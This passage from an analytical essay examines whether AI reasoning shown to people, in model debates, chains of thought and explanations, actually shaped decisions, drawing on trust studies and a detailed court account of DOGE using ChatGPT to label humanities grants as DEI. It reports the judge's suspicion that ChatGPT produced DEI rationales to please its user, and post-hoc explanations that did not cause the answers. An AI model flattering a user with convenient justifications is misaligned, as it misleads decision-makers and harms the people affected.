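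The largest reported gains from debate come from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of three models work out the role of each character in a puzzle, where some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. With four characters, the team's vote was right on 17 percent of puzzles before the debate and 69 percent afterward. With eight, accuracy rose from 3 to 36 percent.

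These gains are far too large for vote counting to explain, but the first vote was an unusually weak starting point. The average agent working alone solved 35 percent of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the vote did, probably because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. The debate also took the agents through the puzzle one character at a time, so some of the gain may come from the extra structured work. Wu and colleagues found that a team's strongest model largely limited how well the team could do. The two best models they highlight corrected themselves in 30 and 34 percent of cases after starting out in a wrong majority, and a weak one did so in only 3.6 percent.

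Debate helps more when the agents have different information. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three agents 375 yes-or-no forecasting questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All three received the most relevant half of the documents for each question, and the researchers divided the other half among them. Accuracy rose from 74.1 percent without discussion to 77.9 percent after the agents exchanged forecasts and reasons.

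Here the agents needed to see each other's reasoning. When they shared only their forecasts, accuracy was 70.4 percent, lower than with no discussion. Shu's judges had all read the same code, so they could learn little from each other's reasoning, but these agents could learn about a private document only from the reasoning of the agent that had it. Adding a third round of discussion lowered accuracy to 75.7 percent.

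The gain is about 14 questions out of 375. Repeated runs with three models all showed an improvement, ranging from 1 to 4 points. Agents that shared every document also reached 75.7 percent after discussion, so splitting up the evidence accounts for only about two points of the final accuracy.

### When the first vote had settled the matter

Suppose a bank gives the same loan file to three copies of a model. Two vote to refuse and one to approve, and after a debate all three vote to refuse. The bank tells the applicant that three AI models discussed the case and all agreed. The debate did not change the outcome of the first vote, and the unanimity came mostly from the discussion, but the applicant might reasonably take it as stronger grounds for refusal than a single model's verdict.

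The debate may still have mattered. When groups in Batra and colleagues' study started with a 2–1 split and ended up unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time. In the other 17 to 27 percent, they chose a different answer, so a divided panel can change its decision. The debate would have been much less likely to change the decision if all three models had seen the same file and voted to refuse at the start.

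The bank could apply the counterfactual test by rerunning the debate with messages that favor approval. It could then rerun the debate with bare verdicts in place of the arguments, because agents may respond only to how many others disagree. In Shu's experiment with random verdicts unrelated to the code, 89.5 percent of the judges' changes went toward the majority they had seen. If bare verdicts have the same effect as full arguments, the vote count influenced the decision and the arguments the bank displays did not.

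A final model that reads the debate and writes the answer may also decide for reasons other than the arguments in the debate. It could restore a correct minority answer, which majority voting often discards, according to *Minority Sentinel* (2026). But Shu cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read the full debate and could overturn the majority, and only 42.7 percent of its reversals were right. A leader or chairman model may therefore ignore a good discussion or override a good vote, and an outsider would need both the first answers and the full discussion to tell whether it had.

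The bank can avoid the misleading impression by reporting the first vote, 2 to 1, alongside the final one. Shu recommends running any outside check before the judges look again or see each other's verdicts, while their disagreement can still point to likely errors.

The debate would be more likely to matter if the models had different files, for example if one had the applicant's bank statements and another had an employer's letter. Research products come closer to this. The agents in xAI's system can specialize in different parts of a task and gather information from different sources, so their discussion may well contribute to the answer. But the company encrypts the other agents' work, so users can't check whether it does.

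## What people believe when a machine shows its reasons

Displayed reasoning that had no effect on a decision is theater only if it makes people more likely to accept the decision. Researchers test this by comparing how people react to the same decision with and without the reasoning. People may be right to accept a decision more readily when they see reasoning for it, because good reasoning can help them recognize a good decision. Some experiments therefore include wrong answers to test whether displayed reasoning makes people more likely to accept those too.

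### Answers that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every one they judged correctly.

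The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each other group also saw the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation written afterward to defend the answer, or a text written afterward that argued both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
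| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Later defense of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and later explanations are "persuasive but not informative". This fits the later explanations fairly well, since people who read them accepted more right and wrong answers alike. It doesn't fit the chain of thought, because people who read it accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and judged as many answers correctly as people who read arguments on both sides.

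The two-sided arguments were best at keeping people from accepting wrong answers. The paper calls them the only display that improved people's judgment of both right and wrong answers, but its own figures show that the summary did too, by a smaller margin. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent could easily be due to chance.

A model wrote the arguments after the answer was given, so they did not contribute to it. If the benefit is real, text can help people judge a decision that it did not cause.

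Participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the later defenses, but for only 56.5 percent of the raw chains of thought. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the defenses and had no part in reaching the answers. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found the same preference. People rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning as harder to follow and less faithful than either summaries or later explanations of it.

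A chain of thought that people found helpful could also mislead them. When participants rated the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the experiment were right. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged more accurately, because most answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong. Confused reasoning was therefore a useful warning, which a tidier text written afterward might remove.

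### Reasoning next to a recommendation

People are better placed to resist a machine's advice when they have information it lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. They saw each candidate's scores for education and experience, decided whether to hire, read a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. For the last 20 of the 40 candidates, they also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. The researchers designed the task so that people with this extra score could outperform the AI.

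One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group saw one line of reasoning, and a third group saw three lines.

| Final decisions that matched the AI's recommendation | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| With the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

With the extra score, participants agreed with the recommendation about four more times in every 100 decisions when they saw the reasoning. Showing three lines of reasoning raised agreement no more than showing one. Participants read a rewritten version of the model's raw reasoning, so the text they saw could not itself have influenced the recommendation.

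The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 percent in the group without reasoning, 16.2 percent with brief reasoning and 15.0 percent with extensive reasoning. The researchers conclude that showing reasoning led people to rely less on their own knowledge. But reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when it made sense to follow the AI. This left less room for improvement later, which may explain part of the difference.

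People may also enjoy reasoning that doesn't help them. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten logic problems like those on the American law school admission test. Some saw only a model's answer, some saw its full reasoning first, and some saw a summary next to the answer. With the summary, participants did no better than with the answer alone, but they trusted the system more and enjoyed using it more. The full reasoning from one openly available model, which was very long, made participants do worse.

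Participants in all three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done. The researchers linked this to how pleasant the system was to use, but not to how much people trusted it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that easy-to-read text makes people feel they have understood the problem.

People notice some bad reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a model's answers to simple factual questions, with either a sound rationale or a flawed one. One flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still reached the correct answer, that Miami isn't on the West Coast. Participants accepted 94 percent of answers with sound rationales and 86 percent of those with flawed ones.

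People may have noticed the flaws despite the high second figure, because anyone who knows where Miami is can accept the answer and disregard the rationale. The researchers also added a sentence to some rationales stating that the model was certain or unsure of its reasoning. People accepted 96 percent of the answers with the certain version and 84 percent with the unsure version. This is a clearer warning, because the gap was larger than the one between sound and flawed rationales even though the sentence gave no evidence about the question.

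### Letters from a government office

An applicant who receives an official letter usually has less information than the participants in these experiments, who could study the problem or the resume. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested how the reasons in such a letter affect how fair it seems. They showed 4,250 people in Germany three official decisions, about an asylum seeker's request to move to another city, a daycare place and admission to a master's program. Some letters had an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

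The researchers also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, every letter refused a place, and a parent might read one of the following:

- No reason at all.
- A statement that the office allocates places under the "applicable regulations".
- The general rule, which refers to the capacity of the daycare centers.
- The rule, and a statement that the parent could have received an offer by considering centers farther away.
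- The rule, and a statement that the chosen centers have no free places.

Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaged over the three cases, each kind of reason raised the rating by the following amounts compared with no reason:

| Reason given | Signed by an official | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
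| What could have changed the outcome | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this case was decided this way | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones with every kind of letter. The gap was about half a point or more when the letter did not discuss the individual case, and only about 0.2 points when it did.

The readers could not check whether the office had really used the reason it gave. Suppose again that a bank's head office has stopped lending in a certain town, and the bank's letter to an applicant there blames their income. That letter gives a specific reason about the individual, the kind that raised fairness ratings most. It would probably seem as fair as an honest letter with the same wording. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't vary whether the reasons were true, and the participants were judging other people's cases.

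### Explanations that say nothing

The parent learns nothing from the sentence about applicable regulations, since any office is supposed to follow its regulations. Henning and Langenbach call it a placebo and compare it to an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. A member of Langer's team asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was for a few copies, adding "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as giving a real reason, which was being in a rush. When it was for many copies, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

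Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in 2019, using a prototype that recommended meals. In their small laboratory study, participants trusted the prototype about as much when its explanations contained no information as when they were real.

The German experiment had far more participants and found a more limited effect. The empty sentence achieved about half the gain of a specific reason when an official had signed the letter, but only about a quarter when the decision was automated. In signed letters, people rated it about as fair as a specific reason when the case was university admission, but it was not clearly better than no reason when the case was the asylum seeker's. The stakes alone don't explain this difference, because a place in a master's program is also important, although Langer's result might suggest that empty reasons fail when more is at stake.

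Two experiments with a mock version of a system used by the Dutch police suggest that the content of an explanation may matter little. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that in the first, with 717 people, explaining the procedure, the rationale, or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted.

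The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's visible effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. The German results only partly support this, because people gave some credit for an empty sentence but much more for a reason about the individual case.

### Notices, audits and appeals

Other signs of good procedure do not always lead people to accept a decision. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys, each with roughly 400 to 500 Americans, about automated decisions by companies, ranging from song suggestions to hiring. Each person rated 20 to 30 short descriptions from −100 to 100 by how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate. Some descriptions mentioned a safeguard, such as a notice that a computer had made the decision, an outside audit or a right to appeal.

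In the survey that varied only the type of decision and the safeguard, people rated decisions with an appeal 4.5 points higher than those with a notice. They rated decisions with an audit, human oversight or an impact assessment (a study of the system's likely effects) 3 to 7 points lower than those with a notice. Other features of the decision had much larger effects in separate surveys, where a bad outcome lowered ratings by 44 points and the use of race lowered them by 47.

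Martin and Waldman conclude that notices and impact statements generally don't make decisions seem more legitimate. The evidence is weaker for notices, because the analysis used them as the baseline for the other safeguards. Judging whether a notice is better than no notice requires comparing separate surveys, and their results conflict. When the descriptions left out the outcome, average ratings were lower in the survey with safeguards (18.6) than in the one without (25.5). When they included the outcome, ratings were higher with safeguards (19.3 compared with 14.1).

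The same two researchers got a clearer result for government decisions such as parole and health benefits. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) report an average rating of −26.4 for automated decisions with no safeguard, −3.9 with a notice and 8.9 with human oversight. But the no-safeguard descriptions stated that the organization neither notified citizens nor provided oversight. That admission may have lowered the ratings, and a real agency would be unlikely to include it in its letters.

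These notices gave no reasons, so they don't contradict the finding that reasons make letters seem fairer. They do suggest that not every procedural safeguard impresses people. In the company surveys, only the appeal clearly did better than a notice, and it is also the one safeguard that gives people a chance to change the result. It raised the average rating of decisions with bad outcomes from −4 to 18, but made no significant difference when the decision used race. But participants only read that an appeal existed, and they would have read the same words if the review board rejected every case. An appeal can therefore make a decision seem fairer without giving people a real chance to change it.

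### Advice from a panel

People find it hard to keep their own opinion when several AI advisers agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) asked people in Japan to predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would commit another crime within two years, or would want a second date. In the main study, 260 people made 50 predictions each. After each prediction, they received advice with short explanations from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. Each adviser was right 70 percent of the time, and the advisers did not discuss the cases.

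Three advisers improved accuracy over one in the income and dating tasks, from about 71 to 74 percent and from 64 to 68 percent. Five advisers brought no further benefit. The number of advisers had less effect on how far people relied on them than whether they agreed, as the results for panels of three show:

| Task | Switched to the panel's answer, 3–0 | Switched, 2–1 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong panel, 3–0 | Kept it, 2–1 |
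|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

The first two columns cover cases where the person initially disagreed with the majority. A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a correct answer. With five advisers, a 4–1 split still helped people improve their predictions, but a 3–2 split did not. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them.

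People in this experiment had some reason to follow a unanimous panel, because the advisers had answered separately and were usually right when all five agreed. Batra and colleagues found that unanimity after a debate is much weaker evidence. An applicant who learns that three models all favored refusal can't tell whether they agreed independently or after a debate. If the applicant reacts as these participants did, reporting the original 2–1 vote would make the refusal considerably easier to question.

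Tsuchiya and Baba also presented some panels in a more human-like way. People found these advisers more useful in some tasks, but on average were no more likely to give in to them.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can find the steps that counted by reading the reasoning closely, which might keep them from being misled. They used school mathematics problems solved by two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning, kept everything else, and had the model generate a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the removed one.

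Eighty university graduates read a model's reasoning up to a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences it had depended on. They also saw what the model wrote when the correct sentence was missing. They averaged 29 percent correct, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best participant got 48 percent. Participants with AI experience or a scientific background did no better, nor did those who took longer. The most popular choice was right on only 40 percent of the questions.

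In one problem, a runner named James does 60-meter sprints. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence giving the same distance looks like the obvious source, but removing it made no real difference, probably because the model could still read the distance in the question. Without the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," however, the model moved on to something else.

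This example also shows the limits of the test. Removing the remark changed what the model wrote next, but the problems were so easy that the model may have reached the same final answer either way. The participants failed to predict how the text would continue, which is different from recognizing what decided the answer. Their results also depended on the model. They scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, well above chance, and 20.9 percent on Qwen's.

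Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a measure that is closer to the decision itself:

importance of a step = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance just before it

Researchers estimated a small model's chance of reaching its final answer from different points in its reasoning by having it continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that both look like ordinary self-checking. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance stayed the same. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a certain point, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

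The readers in this experiment were other language models, which had to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Only about 2 percent of the steps in the main test were important. Even the best untrained reader scored only about a ninth of the maximum that the precision of the measurements allowed. Training raised the score to about half of that maximum for solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but to only 10 to 20 percent of it for solutions that ended in a right answer.

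Du and colleagues suggest that an obvious mistake may be easier to spot than the step that led to a correct answer. Some wrong solutions also invented an answer in the last line, which is easy to flag. So a refused loan applicant may well find a blatant error in the model's reasoning if there is one, but would have much more trouble telling which of several sensible-looking sentences led to the refusal.

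## ChatGPT's rationales for canceled humanities grants

In April 2025, hundreds of American scholars, museums and universities lost federal grants after ChatGPT wrote one-sentence reasons for canceling projects like theirs. Their cancellation letters didn't include those reasons, which became public only because some grantees sued.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research, books, archives and exhibitions. More than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million, ended within a few days, the largest cancellation since Congress created the agency in 1965. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut spending, ran the process. The fullest account of it is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, dated May 7, 2026, by McMahon,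 the federal judge who heard the case.

### How a grant got its rationale

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Other targets included environmental justice and "gender ideology." NEH staff reviewed the grants made since Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to these subjects. The acting chair later testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants for possible cancellation, but a rating alone did not cancel a grant.

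Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE first met the agency's leaders on March 12. Neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay," "tribal" and "melting pot," and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants." The agency sent the two men the staff ratings on March 13.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT their descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and later admitted that he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood the term. The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, lists the court exhibits on its page *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*.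 According to that page, Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions and also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description."

Here are four of the answers:

| Project | Answer | Part of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | Yes | "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
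| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| History of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes | "impacting waste management and infrastructure codes. #DEI" |
| Discussions of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | "focuses on veterans" |

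The explanation for the Colfax film at least mentions something people commonly associate with DEI. The one for the concert recordings would fit almost any archive, and the one for the plastics history makes a connection to DEI only in its hashtag. The plastics explanation also ran to nearly 180 characters and began with "This description," so ChatGPT didn't reliably follow even the format instructions.

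McMahon suspects ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to label grants as DEI, and supplied them to satisfy the user. That may be right, but the wording of the question could explain many of the labels on its own. It asked whether a project related "at all" to DEI without defining the term, and almost any project about people has some connection to diversity or inclusion. One whaling museum seems to have received a "Yes" because its description promised an "inclusive" exhibit. Submitting the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI, and counting the changed answers, could test this explanation.

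ChatGPT wrote each explanation after its "Yes" or "No," so the explanation can't have influenced that label. The label or explanation could affect the grants only later, when people at DOGE or the agency used the label or read the explanation.

### The acting chair and the letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into his spreadsheets and combined them with the staff ratings. The resulting lists marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a short explanation in a column headed "DEI Rationale." Fox sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair. Under the law that created the agency, the chair decides on grants with advice from a council of private citizens.

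Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he had not known this and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

On March 31 Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side." Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. The next day McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose "DEI Rationale" made clear that they had no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision." Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

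The letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff drafted them, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with the grant agreement, and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI, the Biden administration or ChatGPT.

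At least one of these reasons had no basis in the review. Fox and Cavanaugh hadn't checked whether any grantee had broken the terms of a grant, so proof of compliance would have made no difference. They had read only the short descriptions in the spreadsheet, and Cavanaugh confirmed that they had not looked at applications or project websites.

### What the first official record left out

The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued in May 2025, as did a second group made up of the Authors Guild and several individual grantees.

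When someone challenges a federal agency's decision in court, the agency normally has to produce the documents its decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. They did not show how the grants were selected and did not mention DOGE's role, the keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025, Judge McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record, ordered the government to complete it, and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

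The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and in January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first record as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith.

In July 2025, when the record was still limited, the judge temporarily blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds but found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. With the new evidence from discovery, the plaintiffs later won on that claim too.

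Some evidence is probably permanently lost because the three men had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon criticized this but refused to penalize the government, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

### Would a "No" have saved a grant?

McMahon found that DOGE selected grants for cancellation using ChatGPT's rationales, the keyword searches, the DEI ratings and the fact that the grants dated from Biden's presidency. Good evidence supports this finding. Fox said he was trying to find more grants to cancel, and ChatGPT's answers went directly into the lists. Neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's "Yes." Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list of grants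 to keep. By the judge's count, DOGE marked 1,057 grants as related to DEI and canceled them "on that basis and that basis alone."

The counterfactual test asks whether those grants would have survived if the answer had been "No." Most of them probably would not.

DOGE was already considering nearly all of these grants for cancellation before ChatGPT assessed them. On March 12, the day before the agency sent the staff ratings that Fox's ChatGPT review started from, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants." It listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still unspent, money that could "presumably be clawed back." McDonald testified that the aim was to start with a "clean slate" as far as possible. The spreadsheet was a list of grants to review, not yet a decision to cancel them, but the final cancellation lists were even longer, with about 1,477 grants. DOGE listed roughly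 97 percent of the grants for cancellation and kept only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as editions of the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

The criteria also widened during the review. Wolfson first understood that DOGE was looking for grants related to DEI, but he testified that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear they also meant grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

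McDonald's email comes close to a real-life version of the counterfactual test. Some rationales on the cancellation list gave no ground for cancellation even by DOGE's own standard. McDonald, the acting chair, pointed this out, and DOGE canceled the grants anyway. The comparison is imperfect because McDonald later explained that he was also worried about grants with a "Yes" and a poor explanation. But Judge McMahon also recognized a separate group of plaintiffs whose grants DOGE had canceled without marking them as DEI, and found the group large enough to sue together. Courts presume that a group of 40 is large enough.

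McMahon doesn't give the most useful figure, the number of grants that ChatGPT marked "No" and DOGE canceled anyway. Subtracting the 1,057 grants marked as DEI from the 1,477 on the lists leaves 420, but ChatGPT didn't mark all of these "No". If Fox's spreadsheet contains every description he submitted, at least 315 of the 1,477 grants never went through ChatGPT. The 1,057 may also include grants that DOGE marked because of the staff ratings, since the final lists combined those ratings with ChatGPT's answers.

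The missing figure matters because the label's apparent influence depends on it. If ChatGPT had answered "No" for 200 grants and 20 of them survived, while every grant with a "Yes" was canceled, a "No" would have given a grant a one-in-ten chance of surviving. The label would have been an input to a few decisions and made no difference to the rest. If only 25 grants had received a "No" and 20 of them survived, the label would have mattered far more.

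DOGE may still have used the rationales to build its lists, much as in the example of the two assassins. ChatGPT's "Yes" may have put a grant on the list, but the wish to clear out Biden's grants would probably have put it there even if ChatGPT had answered "No."

The judge's own findings point to such an overlap. McMahon writes that DOGE canceled the 1,057 grants because of DEI alone, but later describes them as "uniformly flagged for termination because they were 'Biden Grants.'" These can't both be the full explanation. McMahon did not have to choose between them, because the ruling held that each motive was unconstitutional. The government therefore could not have saved the cancellations by arguing that it would have made them anyway because Biden's administration had awarded the grants.

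The label could have mattered most to the few grants that survived. If Cavanaugh described the rule correctly, a "Yes" would have taken any of them off the list of grants to keep. But the American Historical Association describes that list as the work of McDonald and Wolfson, so their recommendations may have saved those grants regardless of ChatGPT's answers. If so, McDonald had slightly more influence than the judge implied by calling him "powerless." At his deposition, however, he could not explain why a grant for an encyclopedia of Virginia had survived when others that concerned inclusiveness had not.

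### Who was the column for?

The grantees never saw the rationales, which could work as legitimation theater only on people who did. The public got a much shorter version in May 2025, when DOGE posted on X that it had canceled a list of grants and that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes."

McDonald was therefore the column's main reader outside DOGE, and it only partly persuaded him. He defended only grants whose rationale failed to show a DEI connection, which suggests he accepted the column as a fair basis for discussion. He might have objected more strongly if he had known a chatbot had written it. But he noticed that some of the rationales didn't support cancellation, and under questioning he rejected several more. In one of these, ChatGPT had linked a project to digitize old books with movable flaps to DEI as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts." McDonald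 said this mischaracterized the grant.

He had already written that the decision was DOGE's when he let it use his name despite his objections, so his consent is weak evidence that the rationales persuaded him. Nobody has tested how he or anyone else would have reacted to the same list without the column.

McDonald's signature is a clearer example of a display that did not affect the decision. McMahon calls his name on the letters a "fig leaf," meant to make it look as if the official with legal authority had canceled the grants. The signature was not machine reasoning, so it does not meet the definition of legitimation theater, but it may have done more than the rationales to make the cancellations look proper. A grantee who received the letter had no reason to suspect that McDonald, the acting chair, had asked DOGE to spare some of the grants.

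### The government's defense

The government argued that the cancellations were a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the final decision. It did not deny that DOGE had canceled grants because it thought they related to DEI. But its lawyers played down ChatGPT's role, saying that Fox had used it only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions. Fox called the chatbot's answers an "intermediary step."

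Judge McMahon answered that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the defense to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it," and to a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented cases in a brief the lawyer filed.

The government could have used the same facts to argue more strongly that ChatGPT's explanations are poor evidence of what DOGE's staff were thinking. An explanation that ChatGPT wrote after answering "Yes" doesn't show why Fox made his decision, and may not even show what caused ChatGPT's answer. But Fox's testimony largely undermined that argument. Asked why the Colfax documentary was DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." He also defended the label on a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis had forced into slave labor, saying that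 it concerned Jewish culture and women's voices.

Fox gave these answers about ten months after the cancellations, and he was explaining classifications that ChatGPT had made. People in the card-trick experiments also sincerely explained choices they hadn't made, so his testimony alone doesn't prove what he thought at the time. His keyword list, which included "gay," "indigenous" and "immigrants," is better evidence because he wrote it before he received the staff ratings.

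Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, argues that the exchange with ChatGPT made the government's discriminatory motive unusually plain, and calls such evidence extremely rare in constitutional cases. Fox had put his question in writing, and ChatGPT's answers often named the race or sex of the people a project was about. An official who read the same descriptions and marked them without recording a reason would have left much less for a court to examine. Ascher overstates ChatGPT's role, however, in writing that DOGE adopted its answers as the basis for canceling more than 1,400 grants, because DOGE canceled some of them without any DEI mark.

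### The ruling and the appeal

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds, and the rationales mattered to each of them to a different degree.

ChatGPT's rationales mattered least to the finding that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress had given power over the grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was purely advisory. The cancellations would have been unlawful on this ground even if every rationale had been accurate and thoughtful.

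The second ground was the First Amendment. The government doesn't have to fund every kind of speech, but the judge held that it cannot withdraw grants for private scholarship because it dislikes the views it sees in them, or because it associates them with a previous administration. ChatGPT's answers helped prove the first motive, as did the government's admissions and the headings of its spreadsheets. It didn't matter whether ChatGPT had applied the label correctly.

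The rationales mattered most to the third ground, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases the rationale showed that ChatGPT had labeled a project as DEI solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. The judge compared the West Texas veterans project with one on the experiences of Chinese American veterans, which received a "Yes," and attributed the different answers to race.

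That explanation is plausible, but these two descriptions differed in more than race, unlike the resumes, which differed only in the name. The judge also relied on Fox's keyword list and testimony to reach the legal conclusion. The government argued that the cancellations served legitimate aims such as rewarding merit and cutting waste, but the judge found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects, and noted that race and sex measure neither merit nor waste.

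The order requires the government to withdraw the cancellation notices, tell every affected grantee about the ruling and refrain from canceling the same grants again on similar grounds. It does not require the government to pay the money immediately. A grantee who claims a contractual right to payment may have to bring a separate case in another court.

The dispute has since moved to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The court is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. A reversal on that point alone would leave the other two grounds in place. The scholarly associations have separately appealed over the closing of NEH offices and programs, and ACLS (2026) expected the court to hear that appeal on May 29,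 2026.

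## Risk scores in criminal sentencing and bail

American judges often get a score that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, with no written reasoning. The spreadsheets that DOGE used to cancel grants included at least a short explanation for many projects. The evidence about how risk scores affect real decisions is unusually good because one Wisconsin county ran an experiment in which court officials saw the score in only half of their bail hearings.

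### What the judge sees

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk from their criminal file and an interview. Its report shows three bars, each scored from 1 to 10, for the risk of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending (Bradley, 2016, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*). The report on Loomis also listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). The developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret, so a defendant can check the answers but cannot see how much each one counts.

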